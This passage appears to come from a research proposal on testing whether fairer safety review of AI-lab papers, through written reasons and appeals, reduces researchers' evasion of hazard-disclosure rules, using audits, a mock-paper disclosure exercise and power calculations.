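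Timing matters because a grievance can follow an offense. The study would therefore start before anyone has a decision to resent:

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before submission | Belief in the hazard, trust in the reviewers, past compliance, importance of the paper to the researcher's career |
| One week after the decision | Perceived fairness of the procedure and of personal treatment, anger, belief in the hazard again |
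| One month after, with any appeal still pending | A disclosure exercise |
| One year after | An audit of published work, plus complaints, appeals and resignations |

To measure perceived fairness, the researchers could adapt the paired ratings of actual and ideal boards in *Performance of IRBs in China*. Unlike a single rating, the gap between the two shows how far a board falls short of what the respondent wants. Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Such evaluators would be well placed to run the study and withhold the answers from the companies.

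The study should measure evasion with an audit instead of self-reports. The audit would compare the version of each paper that reviewers approved with what the authors published, presented or posted as code. But evasion may be too rare for an audit alone to be enough. Distinguishing a rate of 7.6% from 11% with 80% power would require about 1,150 researchers per condition, and more because people on the same team tend to be similar. Few companies can have that many restricted authors.

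The disclosure exercise would produce more data from fewer people. Each researcher would prepare a review form for a harmless mock paper containing one detail that the rules require authors to declare. Declaring it would mean an extra day of paperwork. Researchers would have agreed in advance to occasional tests, much as office workers accept fake phishing emails, but wouldn't know which submission was the test. If 30% left the detail out under one condition and the odds of omission were 1.5 times as high under the other, about 420 researchers per condition would be enough to detect the difference, before adjusting for the grouping of researchers in teams. Burbano and Chiles (2021) also observed misconduct directly, in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*. They had gig workers do real paid tasks and tested whether communicating the employer's values or threatening to monitor them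 affected how much they cheated.

The exercise must happen while appeals are pending, because a successful appeal removes both the grievance and the reason to evade. Even then, omitting a detail from a form is less serious than publishing a hazard, so the audit would still be needed to check whether people who hide things in the exercise also hide them in their own papers.

Written reasons could reduce evasion by making the review seem fair, or by convincing the researcher that her paper is dangerous. The offer of an appeal contains no information about the hazard. If only written reasons reduced omissions, and belief in the hazard also rose, persuasion would be the likelier explanation. If offering an appeal reduced omissions as well, fairness would be likelier. If researchers rated the review as much fairer but left out the detail just as often, that would be strong evidence against the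 prediction, at least for acts of this size.
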